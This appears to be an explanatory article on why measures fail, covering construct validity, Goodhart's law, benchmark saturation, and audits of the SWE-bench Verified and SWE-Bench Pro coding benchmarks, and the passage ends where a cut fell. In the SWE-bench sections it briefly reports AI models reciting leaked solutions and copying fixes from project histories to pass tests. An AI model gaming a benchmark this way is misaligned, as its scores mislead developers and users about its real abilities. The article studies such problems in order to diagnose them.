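# When a Measure Fails: Changing the Target or Fixing the Practice

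## What a measure is and the parts of it that can change

Schools, hospitals, governments and AI developers use numbers to guide decisions about qualities nobody can observe directly. A reading score stands in for the ability to understand a text, and a waiting-time figure stands in for how promptly a hospital treats people. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. A field sets a target when it agrees on a construct, a way to measure it and the level that counts as success.

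In AI, the usual instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. Benchmark results can change the direction of a field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency. This result helped cause a long slump in interest and funding.

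A measure can stop being useful because everyone gets the top score, because its questions are faulty or have leaked, or because it never captured what mattered. Results can also be poor when the measure is sound, and then the teaching, treatment or training needs fixing. Telling these situations apart requires knowing which parts of a measure can change.

### Four layers behind one figure

Suppose a state education department announces that 46 per cent of its ten-year-olds are proficient readers, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Children may be reading better, but the percentage depends on four parts of the measure, and a change in any one of them could have produced the rise.

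| Layer | What it is | A change that could raise the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | What schools do to produce readers | More or better teaching |
| Construct | What the department means by "reading" | Counting the understanding of texts heard aloud |
| Test | The passages, questions and scoring rules | Easier passages |
| Cut score | The score at which "proficient" begins | A lower threshold |

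The headline figure can rise by the same amount for different reasons. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 40, and "proficient" begins at 260, about 40 per cent of pupils are proficient. That share rises to 46 per cent if better teaching lifts every pupil's score by six points. It also rises to 46 per cent if teaching stays the same and the department either picks passages that are six points easier for everyone or lowers the cut score to 254.

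The layers seldom change one at a time. A department that broadens its definition of reading needs new test questions, and new questions usually need a new cut score. One reform can therefore change three layers in the same year, while schools also keep changing how they teach.

AI benchmarks have the same parts, though many have no cut score and only rank the models. Training is the practice, and "coding ability" might be the construct. The boundaries of the test are harder to define than they are in a school. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, usually score a model together with its scaffold. The scaffold is the surrounding software that governs how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors, so a better one can raise the score of an unchanged model.

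### Construct validity and its two threats

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named for. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), an influential account of the idea, Messick argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. For example, a test in which children read lists of words aloud may support conclusions about how well they decode print but hardly any about how well they follow a story.

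Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Its scores should correlate more closely with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones. Truong and Koyejo give the example of two mathematics benchmarks, one built from grade-school word problems and the other from competition problems. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that excel on one should tend to excel on the other, and scores on either should correlate less with scores on tests of common sense. Teaching the skill should also raise scores, and test-takers who describe their reasoning aloud should show that they are using that skill.

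Construct underrepresentation, one of the two main threats Messick names, means that a test covers too little. A reading test made up of short paragraphs, with every answer stated outright in a single sentence, leaves out inference and the ability to follow an argument over several pages. In Truong and Koyejo's AI example, a test of coding ability that consists only of completing functions leaves out debugging, architecture design, code review, documentation and restructuring existing code.

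Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something outside the construct. In Messick's reading example, some pupils already know the passage well, so they answer from memory and their scores overstate their comprehension. Scores can also be too low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that weak readers appear to know less than they do. For language models, Truong and Koyejo list prompt formatting and the position of the correct option, since many models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. Adding more questions averages out random errors but does not remove a steady bias, so a benchmark can be highly consistent and still mislead. Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training material, closely resembles Messick's familiar passage because the model can answer from memory instead of using the ability being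 tested.

Messick holds that both threats affect all assessments. Someone who dislikes a result can therefore always find a real flaw in the test that produced it, so the existence of a flaw is only weak support for a proposal to replace the test. The flaw's size matters, and so does whether it has grown, since a constant flaw cannot explain a falling score.

What counts as relevant is open to argument. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. The same skill is part of what a test should measure if the subject is "mathematical power", the broader concept that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics adopted. Redefining what a test is meant to measure can therefore turn a flaw into a strength, even if the questions stay the same.

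Messick also separates two sources of harm from low scores. Pupils may do badly because the test omits something they can do or includes something irrelevant that gets in their way, in which case the measurement needs to be improved. If the low scores are accurate, the problem is one of social policy, and a new test will not solve it.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager met a similar problem in the study of organisations. Consultants would give employees the same questionnaire before and after a reform programme and attribute any difference in their answers to the programme. In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), they argued that such a difference can have three sources.

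Alpha change is a real rise or fall in the thing measured, while the scale stays the same. Beta change is a recalibration of the scale. An employee who rated her office's teamwork 4 out of 5 before a training course may rate it 3 afterwards because the course raised her idea of what a 5 looks like, even though her colleagues behave as they did before. Gamma change is a redefinition of the thing measured. If the employee now takes "teamwork" to include open disagreement, which she used to regard as its opposite, her two ratings are about different things.

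A simple model of a test score makes the distinction more exact:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct term is a pupil's level of the quality being measured, here reading. The loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of that quality; if it were zero, good and bad readers would score alike. The intercept is the score of a pupil whose level on the construct is zero, and it rises when the test gets easier. Error covers chance influences on the day, such as a lucky guess or a headache, which average out over many pupils.

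An average pupil with a reading level of 10 takes a test with an intercept of 150 and a loading of 10, so the expected score is 150 + 10 × 10 = 250. In alpha change, the reading level rises to 10.6 and the expected score to 256. In beta change, the reading level stays at 10 but the scale changes. Raising the intercept to 156 gives an expected score of 256, and so does raising the loading to 10.6, though a higher loading also spreads the scores of strong and weak readers further apart. In gamma change, the construct itself changes, perhaps to reading and listening together. The new score may also be 256, but the 6-point difference no longer measures improvement in anything.

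The equation is neater than the idea it translates. Schmitt, who looked for beta change in employees' responses using a statistical model of how answers vary together, complained that beta and gamma change lacked clear definitions. In a questionnaire, the respondents recalibrate the scale in their own heads, but in a school test the testing agency recalibrates it by choosing the questions. The cut score does not appear in the equation because officials apply it after the scoring. Moving it recalibrates "proficient" without changing any pupil's score.

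We also can't tell the kind of change from the layer that changed. Schools that teach reading better produce alpha change. Schools that drill pupils in the question types common on one test have also changed their practice, but much of the gain may be a change in the intercept, meaning that pupils at the same reading level now score higher. Score inflation is a rise in scores that is larger than the rise in the construct.

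Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, therefore state that a researcher may infer alpha change only after ruling out gamma and beta change. But people announcing results to the public usually assume improvement until somebody objects. Specialists dispute the statistical methods for separating the three kinds of change. Terborg and colleagues (1982), for example, in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, found serious problems of interpretation in Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson's technique.

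### What pressure does to a measure

A measure can change because people come to depend on it, as well as because someone alters it. *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975) discusses the British authorities' attempts to control the money supply. Economists had found seemingly stable relationships between money, incomes and interest rates, but these broke down in the years when policy came to rely on them. Goodhart's law, in the original wording quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that any regular pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a later paraphrase, now better known, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

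Goodhart's original law is narrower and in one way more useful. Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities it describes can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A reading test may have tracked comprehension closely in years when no teacher's salary depended on it, but that record is weaker evidence of how well the test will track comprehension once salaries depend on it.

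Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the processes it should monitor. Unlike Goodhart's law, Campbell's therefore covers damage to the practice as well as to the measure. Campbell applied it to schools, arguing that achievement tests may be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers.

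Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta followed the process through to its effect on the choice of measures, in *The Performance Paradox* (1994). Measures "run down": with use, the differences between performers shrink, until the measure no longer separates good from bad. van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, set out the four processes that Meyer and Gupta hold responsible:

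- **Positive learning.** People get better at the task until nearly all of them do well. In AI the resulting condition is saturation, in which the top models sit near the ceiling of a benchmark.
- **Perverse learning.** People find out what the measure covers and improve only that. Britain's National Health Service promised that no patient would wait more than two years for an operation. The clock started at the first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed consultations. Recorded waits fell and real ones did not.
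- **Selection.** Organisations replace weak performers with strong ones, and those who remain resemble each other.
- **Suppression.** Differences persist, but the organisation ignores them or withholds the data.

These causes are hard to distinguish using the scores alone. Meyer (2003) stresses in *The running down of performance measures* that when measured performance improves, the spread of scores usually narrows, whether or not the underlying performance has improved. A saturated measure could therefore result from real success or from fraud.

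Organisations respond by looking for measures that still show differences, and the new measures tend to be only weakly related to the ones they replace. Meyer, in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, reports that across firms profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency correlate weakly and sometimes negatively. A firm that swaps one of these for another has, intentionally or not, changed its idea of good performance, which is the gamma change described above.

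Swapping measures does not seem to make people happier with them. *Finding Performance* (Meyer, 2002) cites surveys by the US Institute of Management Accountants. The share of respondents who had taken part in changing their company's measurement system rose from 35 per cent in 1992 to 63 per cent in 1996, while the share who called the system poor or less than adequate rose from 35 to 43 per cent. The comparison is loose because the first survey covered 350 large companies and the later one about 1,300 of all sizes, but a third of respondents were still dissatisfied in 2001.

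Replacing a measure can still be the right choice. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe Dutch police forces that were solving a smaller percentage of crimes while arresting, prosecuting and punishing more offenders than before. More suspects were committing crimes in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average, and the indicator gave petty and serious offences equal weight. The researchers who studied the case were able to conclude that the indicator was at fault, not the police, because they had other records to compare with it.

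### NAEP, a test with little riding on it

The most important such record for American reading is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government has run since 1969. It is given to samples of pupils, each of whom answers only a fraction of the questions, and it produces no individual scores. Teachers and pupils therefore have little reason to prepare for it, and the pressures Campbell described are weak.

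NAEP comes in two versions. The main assessment tests pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 (roughly ages 9, 13 and 17) and reports results for the nation and, in grades 4 and 8, for states. It follows a framework that its governing board revises from time to time. The long-term trend assessment samples pupils by age, at 9, 13 and 17, and has kept its content much more constant since the early 1970s. The main assessment sorts scores into three named levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, and a group below Basic. In fourth-grade reading in 2024, Proficient began at 238 on a scale from 0 to 500. People have disagreed for decades about where the lines between levels should fall and what "Proficient" should mean.

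## Finding out why a measure has failed

Before changing a test, or the teaching or training behind it, a field needs to know why the measure has failed. Six causes are common. Anyone with the published results can check whether scores have hit a ceiling, but finding faulty questions takes experts, and checking whether a rise in scores reflects real improvement takes a second test.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
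|---|---|---|
| The test is at its ceiling | Compare the gaps between top scores with the margin of error, and the scores with the highest fair score | Tiny gaps close to the ceiling |
| Items are faulty | Ask experts to review items that strong performers fail, and some that they pass | Correct work marked wrong, or incomplete work marked right |
| Answers have leaked | Compare old items with new ones, or prompt a model to recite answers | A drop on new items, or recited answers |
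| Preparation has inflated scores | Give an unfamiliar test of the same construct | Most of the gain disappears |
| The test misses the construct | Test what it leaves out, ideally before anyone has prepared for it | Good scores alongside poor results on the missing parts |
| The practice is bad | Recheck the failures on sound items and on an independent test | The failures remain |

More than one cause can apply. Faulty items can lower a test's ceiling, for example, and leaked answers can hide the faults.

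### Is the test at its ceiling?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. People often use the term once models match human performance, but the paper avoids that definition because human scores are often missing or unreliable, and because models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another.

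If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. All current models may share a weakness, or the test may be too small to separate them. Replacing the benchmark may be premature, because a new kind of model can score well above the others and make it useful again.

To measure how tightly the leaders are bunched, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, as fractions between 0 and 1. They then estimate how large a gap chance alone might produce on a test with n questions:

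SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R is the actual gap divided by this standard error, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

For example, the best model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best scored 98.2 per cent, a gap of 1 point. The formula gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index 0.92.

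That result depends heavily on an unusual formula. The textbook version divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't look unsaturated just because they are large. With the textbook formula, the standard error for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points and the index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. Across all their benchmarks, the two formulas give similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of benchmarks stay in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

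The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the maximum possible score, so five models tied at 40 per cent would get the same index value as five tied at the maximum. LiveBench, which its developers update regularly to limit leaks, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

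Subject to those cautions, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied. The share was 43 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old. That trend alone could be due to chance, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

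Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because how benchmarks are made has changed over time and the crowdsourced ones tend to be older. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The index also doesn't measure leaks, so a private benchmark might saturate as fast as a public one and still give more accurate scores before it does.

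Saturation can also reflect real success, in which case developers need a harder test only to tell the models apart.

### Faulty items: the case of SWE-bench Verified

The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100 per cent if the test marks some correct answers wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of progress in AI coding for about eighteen months.

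Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before a human dealt with the problem, and must write a change that solves it. Automated tests that the model can't see then grade the change. Some failed on the old code and check whether the change solves the problem. The rest passed on the old code and check whether the change has broken anything else. The change must pass all of them.

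Some of these tests were wrong from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that were too specific or unrelated to the reported problem, vague task descriptions, and software environments that made correct solutions fail. OpenAI therefore had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on those 500 tasks later slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of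 the audited tasks.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1 per cent had other problems.

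The audit covered little more than a quarter of the benchmark, but it allows an estimate of the ceiling:

- 59.4 per cent of 138 is about 82 flawed tasks.
- 82 out of 500 is 16.4 per cent.
- A model that did perfect work and failed all 82 would score 83.6 per cent.

The best score of 80.9 per cent was therefore less than 3 points below a fair ceiling, although it seemed to leave 19 points for improvement. With 500 tasks, a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the remaining gap. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a database entry covering 134 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated, which is reasonable if the ceiling is 100 per cent but doubtful if it is 84.

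The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 it audited for being hard to pass. That choice also made it hard to find tests that let incomplete work through, because they are most likely to be in tasks that o3 passed, and the audit left those out.

Few organisations can pay six engineers to read every task. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper way to choose which ones to check. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question. A question that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong may therefore have an incorrect answer key. Experts read the questions that this method flagged on nine benchmarks and found clear flaws in up to 84 per cent of them.

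Even a few bad questions can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that about 5 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score among the models compared to the second-highest. Grading errors also hid much of a leading model's ability on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The statistical method can't flag a question that every model fails, because it relies on differences between strong and weak models. It can also wrongly flag valid questions when a benchmark measures several distinct skills.

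### Have the answers leaked?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that should have been nearly impossible. One came from Django, a popular tool for building websites. Its tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could meet the unstated requirement because its training data included information about the real fix.

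Contamination and faulty items therefore interact. A model that works only from the description fails a flawed task, but one that remembers the original solution can pass it. The ceiling of 83.6 per cent applies only to models that don't remember the solutions. Thirty-one extra passes add 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, which is more than the best score rose in the six months before the audit.

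OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns for each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini produced the description and the changed lines of code when given only a task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

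This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI also reports that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it. But it doesn't say how many points the models gained from this, so its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is a judgement.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejected the charge that public data had made the benchmark invalid. He argued that the models had not memorised the answers, because scores were close to zero at first. The argument has some force, because the human fixes were already public when those early models failed. Having the answers online therefore does not guarantee a high score. But later models, trained after years of public discussion of the benchmark, may have memorised more.

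OpenAI and Anthropic now acknowledge the risk, but both still published their scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note on a score in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch, which says that labs have seen "evidence of memorization". Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says that the company's screens flagged some of the problems in several versions of SWE-bench.

Recited answers show that a leak happened, but other checks give a better idea of its effect. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent between the problems most similar to models' training data and those least similar. Some of that gap may arise because common problems are also easier. Comparing problems by publication date is cleaner, because a model can't have trained on a problem that appeared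 after its training ended. If its results drop sharply on those later problems, contamination is a likely cause.

Answers can also leak during the test. A software project keeps a history of every change, and if the history supplied with a task runs past the date of the bug report, it contains the human solution. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI deletes this later history and blocks internet access when it runs the benchmark.

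### From Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests became available. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had designed Pro to avoid the problems of earlier benchmarks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and Scale hoped this would deter companies from training on them. Human experts also rewrote the task descriptions to add missing requirements. OpenAI checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

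The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months when OpenAI carried out a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it, this time without naming a replacement.

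Three of the four kinds of fault lower scores: overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, raises scores because incomplete work can pass. Leaked answers also raise scores.

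The benchmark must have had faults of both kinds. If all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken had rejected correct work, the highest possible score would have been about 66 per cent, far below the best score achieved. But for about 69 tasks, or 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the problem the engineers named most often was weak tests. That leaves roughly 180 tasks whose main fault should lower scores, and a ceiling near 75 per cent. A model scoring 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks in which correct work was liable to fail. It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them or found the answers in the project's history.

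Changes in how models were tested may also explain part of the rise from 23.3 per cent, which was GPT-5's score in Scale's first runs. GPT-5 later scored 41.8 per cent on Scale's leaderboard at a high reasoning setting, with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns. Those changes could account for about 18 of the 57 points.

The margins of error on such scores don't cover any of this. For a score of 70 per cent on 731 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 731), or 1.7 points, and the 95 per cent margin is about twice that, 3.3 points. This margin allows for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes, but it would be the same if a third of the tasks had wrong answers. On Scale's leaderboard the top two models score 61.5 and 59.1 per cent, a difference too small to establish which is better even if every task were sound.

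OpenAI had a commercial interest in the verdict. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on Pro in tests by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. But independent evidence supports OpenAI's doubts. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June 2026 because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't include tasks that are too easy to pass.

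Scale appears to have said little in reply. The LessWrong post reports that a message left in the benchmark's code repository got no answer, and in October 2026 Scale's main page for Pro still did not mention OpenAI's audit. The benchmark's developers had earlier removed some outdated or unintended tests, including tests that worked only in 2025, according to a notice dated 9 February in the repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

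Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its conclusions for both benchmarks without listing the broken tasks. With that list, anyone could rescore the models on the sound tasks alone and see whether the ranking changed.

### Have scores risen because of preparation?

Scores can become inflated even if every question is sound and nobody has seen the answers. A test includes only a small sample of the possible questions, and teachers soon learn what tends to come up. Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, distinguishes teaching more or better, which should improve pupils' grasp of the whole subject, from shifting time to tested topics and drilling familiar types of question, which may not.

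An audit test can reveal the difference. Researchers give pupils an unfamiliar test of the same subject and see whether the gains on the familiar test carry over. Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), a study of a large American school district that put schools under pressure to raise results. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another, at which point the average mathematics score of its third-graders (aged about 8 or 9) fell by around half a school year. Over the next few years the average climbed back to its old level.

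The initial fall alone proved little, since the two publishers could have set their scales differently. In 1990 the researchers therefore gave the old test to a random sample of classes. These pupils scored about half a school year below those who had taken it in 1986. A difference between publishers can't explain that result. A real decline in mathematics could explain it, but scores on the district's current test had been rising throughout. The most likely explanation is that each cohort had learned the test it was preparing for.

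Koretz and Barron found a larger gap in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Kentucky had introduced a new state test and rewarded or penalised schools for their results. The researchers compared gains on this test with Kentucky pupils' gains on NAEP, the low-stakes national assessment. To compare tests with different scales, they expressed both gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread.

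| Subject and grade | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–1994 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–1996 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–1996 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A gain of 0.76 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 78th. NAEP showed no such improvement in reading and about a quarter of the gain in mathematics. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower their NAEP scores every time, so it could hide a gain only if their effort had fallen between the two dates. Differences in content might explain some of the gap, though Kentucky had modelled its test partly on NAEP.

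AI developers can prepare a model for a benchmark in much the same way, by training it on problems that resemble the test questions but aren't among them. An audit test has to be comparable to the benchmark it checks, however. When Pro came out, the leading models scored about 23 per cent on it and over 70 per cent on Verified, but this gap doesn't show that the Verified scores were inflated, because Scale had deliberately made Pro's tasks harder.

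Scale's private tasks come closer to an audit test because they use code from start-up companies that the models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 scored 23.1 per cent on the public set and 14.9 per cent on the private one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 and 17.8. With only 276 private tasks, the two scores need to differ by a little over 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only GPT-5's drop is that large, though Claude's is close. GPT-5 may have done better on the public set because it had seen that code before, or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with.

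### Does the test miss the construct?

A test that leaves out important skills can produce the same pattern as one with inflated scores, with good scores and disappointing results elsewhere. Timing helps to tell the two apart. Inflation grows as people learn the test, so scores on a new test should agree fairly well with other measures at first and then drift away from them. If the test leaves out important skills, the disagreement should be there from the first sitting.

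It also helps to test directly what the measure leaves out. All the tasks in Verified involve Python, although people used its scores as evidence of skill in software engineering generally. Scale's results on Pro, which includes other languages, suggest that the choice of language matters. Models tended to do better on Python and Go, with some solving over 30 per cent of the tasks. On JavaScript and TypeScript, which many websites use, results ranged from almost zero to over 30 per cent, depending on the model. A Python test would therefore be a poor guide to how well some of these models handle those two languages, even if every faulty task were corrected.

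### Is the bad news correct?

Every test has flaws, so it takes positive evidence to show that a poor result reflects a real failure. The simplest way to get that evidence is to remove the faulty items and look at the results on the rest. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 Verified tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently, and found none in the other 56. The benchmark was unfair to o3 on most of these tasks, but o3 probably wasn't good enough to solve the rest consistently.

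An independent test provides stronger evidence, particularly if the people taking it had no reason to prepare. It can also give a false alarm, as in 1986, when NAEP reading scores fell suspiciously far, largely because the order and timing of the questions had changed. But when an independent test has stayed the same and also shows poor results, the practice is the most likely cause. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores were flat while its state scores rose sharply, so another new test would not have helped the state's fourth-graders read better.

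## Changing the practice and checking the result on an independent test

If a test is sound and the results are poor, the remedy is to teach, treat or train differently. Scores on the original test are then weak evidence of whether the change worked, because people have been trying to raise them. An independent test gives better evidence because it measures the same construct, but nobody designed the new practice to raise scores on it. A real improvement should raise scores on both tests, though usually by less on the independent one.

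Suppose new lessons raise reading comprehension by 0.2 standard deviations, and practice with the school's own test adds another 0.3 to scores on that test, for a total gain of 0.5. An independent test should show a gain of 0.2 at most, and probably less, because it will include topics and kinds of text that the lessons didn't cover. A smaller gain on the independent test is therefore normal even for a successful programme. A gain close to zero, like Kentucky's in NAEP reading, is a reason to doubt that the construct improved at all.

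A test is independent only in relation to a particular practice. The same test can be a fair check on one programme and the target of another, and it can lose its independence once schools or developers start preparing for it.

### Science lessons that improve reading

Readers understand a text more easily when they already know something about its subject. Youth Today's *Learning science might help kids read better* (2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which weak readers who knew a lot about baseball understood a passage about the game better than strong readers who didn't. James Kim, a reading researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues developed the Model of Reading Engagement (MORE), a programme based on this idea. Its science lessons build on each other over three years, starting with how animals survive, then covering the extinction of the dinosaurs and how living systems work. Pupils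 learn the vocabulary in groups of related words and read related books over the summer.

In the main trial, Kim's team randomly chose 15 of 30 elementary schools in a North Carolina school district to teach the lessons from first to third grade, while the other 15 carried on as usual. All 30 kept their ordinary reading classes. Because of the pandemic, the researchers dropped the second-grade social studies units, moved a shortened version of the third-grade science lessons online and gave it to all 30 schools. The trial therefore compares three years of science and one of social studies with a single year of science, which probably understates the full programme's effect.

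Three reports give results at different stages. Reach Every Reader's *Benefits of the MORE Content Literacy Approach Extend Across Grades* (2021) covers 5,494 first- and second-graders. *A Longitudinal Randomized Trial of a Sustained Content Literacy Intervention* follows nearly 3,000 pupils to the end of second grade. *Time to Transfer*, by Kim, Gilbert and colleagues, covers 2,870 pupils across both groups, up to fourth grade.

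| What the test measured | Grade | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of science vocabulary | 1–2 | 0.50 |
| Depth of social studies vocabulary | 1–2 | 0.56 |
| Understanding of science passages | 2 | 0.18 |
| Understanding of science passages | 3 | 0.14 |
| State reading test | 3 | 0.11 |
| State reading test, 14 months later | 4 | 0.12 |

An effect of 0.50 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 69th, and an effect of 0.11 to the 54th. The further a test was from the content of the lessons, the smaller the effect, as the rule predicts. The same pattern appeared within the second-grade science test, where pupils gained more on passages that used the vocabulary they had learned than on passages without it.

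Transfer doesn't always shrink with distance. In *Leveraging Item Parameter Drift to Assess Transfer Effects in Vocabulary Learning*, MORE pupils had their largest vocabulary gains on words that the lessons had not taught, perhaps because learning words in connected groups makes it easier to pick up others.

The effects on the state test are small, but they are the most persuasive evidence. Kim's team didn't write that test or design the lessons around it, and the advantage had not faded more than a year after the lessons ended. The programme cost about $400 per pupil.

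Scores on the state mathematics test also rose, by 0.12 in third grade and 0.16 in fourth. Youth Today points out that this test was full of word problems, so better readers should do better on it. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* attributes about half of the fourth-grade mathematics effect to third-grade reading. The other half remains unexplained. The lessons may have taught something more general, or the 15 chosen schools may have been slightly better by luck, since there were only 30 schools.

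### Tests written by a programme's developers

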